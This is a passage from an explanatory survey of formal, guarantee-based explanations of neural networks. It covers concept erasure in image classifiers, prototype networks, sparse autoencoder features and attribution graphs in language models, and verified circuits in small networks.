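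Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones, partly because explanations must by definition be subset-minimal. If {taxi} is sufficient for an image, no larger set containing "taxi" can be subset-minimal for it, which leaves fewer images for longer explanations to cover.

SpLiCE failed almost completely on both VGG19 models. It often changed the predicted class before erasing anything, because its sum of a few concepts was too rough a copy of the original vector. Canizales and colleagues dropped it for these models.

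LEACE found contrastive explanations but almost no sufficient reasons. It needs a new calculation for every combination of erased concepts, and testing whether a small set of concepts is a sufficient reason requires erasing nearly the whole vocabulary. The method with 250 proposals tends to find contrastive explanations first, and it ran out of time before finding sufficient reasons. The exhaustive method finished, but pairs of concepts were too small to be sufficient reasons.

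### What the answers depend on

Different erasure methods can give entirely different explanations for the same classifier and photos. For the car images that ResNet18 classifies correctly, orthogonal erasure gives {taxi} as a sufficient reason in 86 percent. With SpLiCE, the most common reason is {wagon, continental, golf, civic}, which covers only 17 percent.

An explanation can also rely on a concept's absence. With orthogonal erasure, the most common reason for cars is "flight" with a negative strength, which covers 88 percent of the images. The vectors of these images point away from "flight", and erasing the concept moves them back to neutral. For deer, one contrastive explanation combines a positive "rack" with a negative "industrial". A rack can be a deer's antlers or a storage shelf, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the model may separate the two meanings internally. But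 the directions come from CLIP's text encoder, which gives the word one vector for all its meanings, so the negative "industrial" may only be correcting for that.

The vocabulary matters just as much. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 frequent words from image captions, kept those with a well-defined meaning, and removed near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names. From the remaining 1,500, they chose the words with the highest average strength, positive or negative, in each model's images.

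They chose the vocabulary size by erasing all the concepts at once. If the class stays the same, something outside the vocabulary is enough to determine it, and the empty set passes the quick check. With 50 concepts for CLIP, LEACE changed the class for 87.5 percent of images, but the other two methods changed it for less than half. With 150 concepts, all three methods changed it for at least 75 percent. When the vocabulary consisted of the most frequent words instead, reaching that level took 650 words.

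Adding a concept to the vocabulary also changes the result of erasing the others. In the example with two directions, erasing "harbour" gives $(0, 0.5)$ if it is the only concept in the vocabulary, but $(0, 1.25)$ if the vocabulary also contains "sea". An explanation that contains only "harbour" therefore still depends on the whole vocabulary.

Some concepts are so close to a class that they explain little. It is unlikely that 86 percent of the car photos show taxis, so the "taxi" direction probably stands for cars in general. Explaining a car prediction with this direction is close to using the one-feature vocabulary from the bird section, where the only concept was the classifier's own output.

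Other explanations make no obvious sense. For satellite images of annual crops, the most common single-concept reasons in VGG19 are "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost", each covering at least 86 percent of the images. Either the model relies on strange patterns that these words happen to match, or the words do not describe what their directions represent. Canizales and colleagues suspect the linear maps for VGG19, which necessarily lose information when they translate its 4,096-entry embeddings into CLIP's 512 dimensions. In one test, a separately trained detector gave "horns" a strength of 0.99 in the original embeddings, but only 0.44 after the embeddings were mapped to CLIP's space and back with nothing erased.

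### Erasing a concept and removing an object

The definition covers erasing concepts from an embedding, not changing the image itself. Canizales and colleagues tested the difference by using an image generator to edit photos according to their contrastive explanations. For example, erasing "sea" and "freight" from the embedding of a ship photo changed its class, so they replaced the sea in the photo with a white background, dirt or grass, and removed the freight.

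The models still assigned 96 percent of the edited images to their original class, and the removed concepts remained positive in the new embeddings. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers concepts from context, for example inferring the sea from a ship even when the ship is on grass. Alternatively, the "sea" direction may partly represent ships, so erasing it removes evidence for the ship itself. In either case, a reader who took the explanation to mean that removing the sea from the photo would change its class would usually be wrong.

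The completions also never add a concept that the image lacks, because erasing can only bring a concept's strength to zero. The reason {sea} might therefore hold under every erasure but fail for a photo that also shows wheels and a road. The completions for the bird classifier did include birds with attributes that the original did not have.

Every completion also keeps the part of the embedding that the vocabulary does not describe. If the vocabulary has 300 independent directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, erasing all the concepts still leaves 212 dimensions unchanged. A sufficient reason therefore holds only with this remainder fixed, and the remainder is specific to the image.

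### Whether any image has an erased embedding

Editing a vector inside a network may produce a vector that no image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. If we combine the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second of $(0, 1)$, we get $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre. They examined three common ways of editing embeddings, and all three moved the embeddings measurably away from the natural ones.

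Changing an embedding into one that no real image produces is harmless if the direction of the change has no effect on the following layers, because the output is then the same as for a natural vector. But the change may also activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave unused. The edited model can then give the expected answer for a reason that never applies to real images. A linear head has no hidden neurons to activate, but the class it predicts for an impossible embedding still doesn't describe any photo.

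Erased embeddings are especially likely to be unnatural. To test {taxi}, the quick check erases 299 of 300 concepts, so it always runs the head on the completion whose concepts differ most from the photo's. The linear map from CLIP's space can also produce negative entries, which a real ResNet18 embedding can't have because its entries are averages of ReLU outputs.

The choice of map matters here too. Canizales and colleagues erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and compared two ways of mapping the embeddings back from it. The erasure should have lowered a detector's reading for wheels from about 0.92. With one map, the reading rose to 10.6. With the other, which they adopted, it fell only to 0.79, so most of the concept apparently remained.

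Researchers can measure such shifts by comparing edited embeddings with the natural variation between inputs, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did for a language model. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths differed by at most about 10 percent, which was within the normal range. Erasing nearly all the concepts from an image's embedding is a much larger change, so the result may well fall outside the normal range.

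Staying close to natural vectors does not prove that an explanation is correct either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that for a real network nobody knows which edits work for the right reason, so there are no known answers to check a test against. A detector could exclude unrealistic completions, as Amir and colleagues proposed, but if the detector is itself a neural network, it can make even a linear head hard to explain.

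### Prototypes instead of erasure

Another formal method keeps the guarantee for real images. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images. These classifiers score each prototype by its best match anywhere in the image, and a linear head adds up the weighted scores.

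In the paper's example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The prototypes have names only for the reader's benefit, because the network represents them just as image patches.

| Prototype | Score in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
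| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. These networks usually explain a decision by showing the best matches, here the royal beak. But another image could also score 8 for the royal beak while scoring 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes. Its total for emperor would be 137, so the royal beak alone does not guarantee the class royal.

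Adding the second-best match is enough to guarantee the prediction. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores more than 3, the worst case for "royal" is that the emperor beak and the shared prototype each score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the model classifies every image that meets these conditions as a royal penguin. The neck patch belongs in the explanation even though it is evidence for the other species, because it limits how high the remaining scores can be.

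The distances between prototypes provide further limits. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 10 from a second, the patch must be between 8 and 12 away from the second. Soria and colleagues turn such limits into ranges for all the scores and calculate the worst case for each rival class. This takes polynomial time and requires no verifier, however many prototypes there are.

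The guarantee covers every possible image whose scores satisfy the conditions, so nobody has to edit an embedding. The ranges may include combinations of scores that no image has, which can make an explanation longer than necessary but never wrong. However, the named scores must match exactly, so a royal beak with a score of 7.9 is not covered, even if the worst case would still favour "royal".

The explanations are also very long. For the 200 bird species, explaining a correctly classified photo took 217 prototypes on average when the method added them in order of their scores. The version based on distances needed 671 pairs of a patch and a prototype, and for misclassified photos it needed all 98,000 pairs. Ten prototypes were usually enough only for handwritten digits, which suggests that most of the short explanations these networks normally show are not sufficient. Soria and colleagues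 acknowledge that people can't use explanations with thousands of parts, and that prototypes do not correspond directly to human concepts.

The design of the head can shorten explanations considerably. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the method to other prototype networks. The shortest explanations came from PIP-Net, where each class depends on only a few prototypes, no weight is negative and no score exceeds 1. Fixing the prototypes that count towards the predicted class determines that class's total exactly, and the method then adds others only until no other class can score higher. With the best variant for each dataset, the explanations averaged 103 prototypes for flowers, 30 for pets and 18 for birds. For two of the other architectures, the distance-based variants ran out of time on the bird photos.

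## Features learned by sparse autoencoders inside language models

Canizales and colleagues took their concepts from a list of English words, and some of those words seemed to match nothing that their models used. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns its concepts from the language model itself. It rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name a feature, for example "Texas" or "legal terminology", after looking at texts in which it is active.

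A language model keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Individual entries of this vector are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than the vector has entries. Each feature gets its own direction, and the directions can overlap with little interference because only a few features are active at a time.

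### A vector as a short sum

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For a vector $x$, the autoencoder computes a list $f$ of feature strengths and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

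The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}),$$

so the reconstruction should be accurate but use few features.

For example, suppose vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: "Texas" is $(1, 0)$, "capital city" is $(0, 1)$ and "Austin" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The vector to reconstruct is $(1.12, 1.66)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1.12, 1.66 and 2, so with a threshold of 1.8 only "Austin" is active. The reconstruction is $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which has a squared error of 0.01. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.11. Using "Texas" and "capital city" instead would reproduce the vector exactly, but the loss would be 0.2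 because two features would be active.

### The dictionary and the active features

The number of features $n$ could be the size of the dictionary or the number of features active on one token. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to tens of millions of features on Claude 3 Sonnet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million features across all layers.

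Publicly released dictionaries are smaller and usually cover one layer each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 32,768 to 131,072 features per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a version with about 262,000 features for most purposes.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Active per token |
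|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 30 to 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues' version | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million in all layers | low hundreds |

For the whole dictionary of one layer of Qwen3-8B, the number of feature sets to search has 19,729 digits. If only the active features count and there are 50 of them, the number of sets falls to $2^{50}$, about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. Trying them all at a millisecond per run of the remaining layers would take 36,000 years. It would take $4 \times 10^{19}$ years for 100 active features, but 12 days for 30, the low end for Gemma, so brute force is just about possible for the sparsest dictionaries.

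That calculation covers one token's vector in one layer and keeps the vectors of all other tokens fixed. A prompt of ten tokens with 100 active features each has 1,000 active features in total, which form about $10^{301}$ subsets.

### Switching features off but not on

Counting only active features also changes what a sufficient reason guarantees. The completions can only switch features off, as with the erased concepts in the previous section, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that switch on any of the 65,486 features that are inactive when 50 are active.

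Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" are active as the model produces the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Completions that only switch features off do not include this case.

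The size of a sufficient reason can depend heavily on whether we can switch features on as well as off. Suppose a model outputs "Austin" if Austin's lead over each of the other 49 state capitals is positive. Each lead is 3 if the "Texas" feature is active and 0 otherwise, minus 4 if the other state's feature is active. When only "Texas" is active and we can only switch features off, "Texas" alone is a sufficient reason for the output. If we can also switch features on, activating "California" reduces Austin's lead over Sacramento to $-1$. The reason must then include the presence of "Texas" and the absence of all 49 other states, which makes 50 features.

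Inactive features can also be part of how the model reached its answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin" therefore requires mentioning that the "can't answer" features are inactive for Jordan. They found these features by comparing the two prompts, but they have no general way to find the relevant inactive features among tens of millions.

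### An exact check at the last layer

The completion check is easy in one place, after the last layer of a model such as Qwen3. There the model rescales the vector and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Rescaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which token scores highest. If we write the vector as a sum of features plus a fixed remainder, the difference between the top token's score and any other token's score has the same sign as a sum of separate contributions from the features and the remainder.

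We can therefore check a set of features exactly by adding up the worst case for each rival token, as for the linear heads in the previous section. With 50 features and 150,000 tokens, each check takes at most 7.5 million additions. There are still $2^{50}$ possible sets, but only about 250,000 of them have four or fewer features.

However, features this close to the output may add little information beyond the output itself. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that only promote one token, such as "say Austin". Giving "say Austin" as a reason is almost as uninformative as explaining that a bird is a cardinal because the classifier's output is "cardinal". Features in earlier layers can be more informative, but the layers after them are not linear, so the quick check no longer works.

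### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never exact. If we keep the remainder $x - \hat{x}$ fixed, a reason holds only for that remainder, as with the named concepts in the previous section. If we drop the remainder, we are explaining a different model, one that uses $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how different that model is. They used transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that predicts the output of a layer's neurons from the layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to all later layers. When they replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer model with ten million such features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably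 higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports about 50 percent for full replacement.

Researchers more often report explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction captures. It is commonly 0.7 to 0.95, but a few very long vectors can make it misleading. If one token in a thousand has a vector 100 times as long as the others, that token accounts for about 91 percent of the total squared length, and an autoencoder can score well by reproducing it alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports, for 44 released dictionaries, the error for the "content" of the vectors separately from the total error.

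Explained variance is also a poor measure of the effect on the model's predictions. He et al. found that allowing 160 active features instead of 80 hardly changed explained variance, but generally brought the model's predictions closer to those of the original model. Keeping $n$ small therefore reduces accuracy.

### Features that split or change

Larger dictionaries tend to contain more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Two prompts with the same answer may therefore have reasons that share no features, even if a person would explain both in the same way.

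A specific feature can also keep a more general one inactive on some inputs that the general one describes. In the example with three directions, "Texas" is inactive for a vector about the capital of Texas, because "Austin" already covers it. Without "Austin" in the dictionary, the shortest accurate description would be "Texas" and "capital city". Ameisen and colleagues describe a general feature with such exceptions, which stands for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A reason that contains such a feature is easy to misread because the feature's name doesn't include the exceptions.

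Dictionaries also differ between training runs that start from different random numbers. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. For one dictionary size, autoencoders that always keep a fixed number of features gave these results:

| Active features | Explained variance | Similarity between runs (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
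| 128 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

More active features improve the reconstruction but make the dictionary less reproducible. The design also matters, since an autoencoder with ordinary ReLU neurons and about 134 active features had a similarity of 0.87 and an explained variance of 0.91.

### Tests with random models and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to recognize where the feature was active. In many settings, especially for larger models, it did almost as well for random models as for trained ones, so a good score on this test does not show that a feature describes something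 the model has learned.

Even a random network gives the word "Texas" a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a "Texas" feature that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models usually responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they are more abstract. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's starting vector with new noise at each occurrence, recognition fell to near chance.

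Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values, or allowed the directions to move only slightly, and trained the rest as usual. This is similar in spirit to the random concepts in the bird section. The main results were:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
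|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Slightly" understates how far the directions could move in the version that allowed movement. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to the start, so it can contain a good deal of learned information. The results still show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

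Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The best design recovered 43 percent, and it recovered almost all the features when every feature was equally common.

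A simpler alternative to learned features is to use the model's own neurons and ignore the weakly active ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares this approach with transcoders and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

### Evidence from changing features

The best evidence for the features comes from changing them and observing the model's output. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. When the "say a capital" features were suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

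Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one case, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line, which ended in that word. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, whereas the same change at other tokens had no effect, so the rhyme was apparently set before the model wrote the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

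He and colleagues similarly made Qwen3 models more likely to refuse requests by strengthening features that were active when a model refused one. Such experiments show that a feature affects the output, but a sufficient reason must also guarantee that nothing else can change the output.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the active features lead to a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's neurons with transcoder features and add the reconstruction errors back in, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, and these contributions are the edges of the graph.

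Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. By default this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
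| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors or removed nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only paths from the prompt to the output that never pass through an error. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, built from ten million cross-layer features, had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so more than a third of its influence passed through at least one part that the graph doesn't explain.

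Later figures are similar or somewhat better, though they come from different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports 0.902 and 0.617 with 360 active features per token.

With 27 nodes, brute force would be easy, since checking all 134 million subsets would take 37 hours at a millisecond each. But the search would hold everything outside the graph fixed, including the parts responsible for the missing 42 percent of completeness.

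A high score also doesn't guarantee that the remaining nodes are a sufficient reason. Suppose three nodes contribute $+4$, $-5$ and $+2$ to the predicted token's lead over the second-ranked token, for a total of 1. If we remove the last node, we keep 9 of the 11 points of absolute influence, or 82 percent, but the lead falls to $-1$ and the prediction changes.

The graphs also leave out how the model selects which tokens to attend to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

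Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against the original model by switching features off. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

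### Circuits with proofs

None of these studies proves that a set of learned features is sufficient for an output. In the closest work with proofs, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search small image networks for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. These circuits are made up of neurons or filters, where a filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image.

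They start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time by setting its output to zero. To check a removal, they combine the original and reduced networks into a single larger network that feeds both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every image close to any of three given images. For comparison, they also run the procedure checking only the three images themselves.

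| Network | Components | Kept, images only | Kept, with proof | Image-only circuits that hold nearby | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Small colour photos | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the others, but most of the others fail for some nearby image. As with pixel explanations, the results depend on the radius within which images count as nearby. For digits, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

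A second guarantee is closer to a sufficient reason. It covers any values the removed components could take together on nearby images, instead of only zero. Proving it took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

Removing components one at a time may not lead to a subset-minimal circuit, because adding a component can make a correct circuit wrong. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components, where the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component equals the second input, which is the correct answer, and the other two both equal the first input. All three together give the correct answer because the last two cancel out. Removing any one of them makes the circuit wrong, even though the first is enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit must meet both guarantees, provided the second guarantee covers at least the same images as the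 first and the components can take any combination of their possible values.

More than one circuit can reproduce a network's answers perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to decide whether two yes/no inputs differ. They tested every possible circuit and found many that matched the network's answers without error. A given circuit also had several valid interpretations.

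Hadad and colleagues' experiments include a digit network with 10,479 parameters, while Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models. A proof about learned features would also have to cover the autoencoder and its reconstruction error, neither of which is part of the original network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make such a proof much shorter than one that checks every input. But the bound covers average performance, so it would not guarantee that any single decision is correct.
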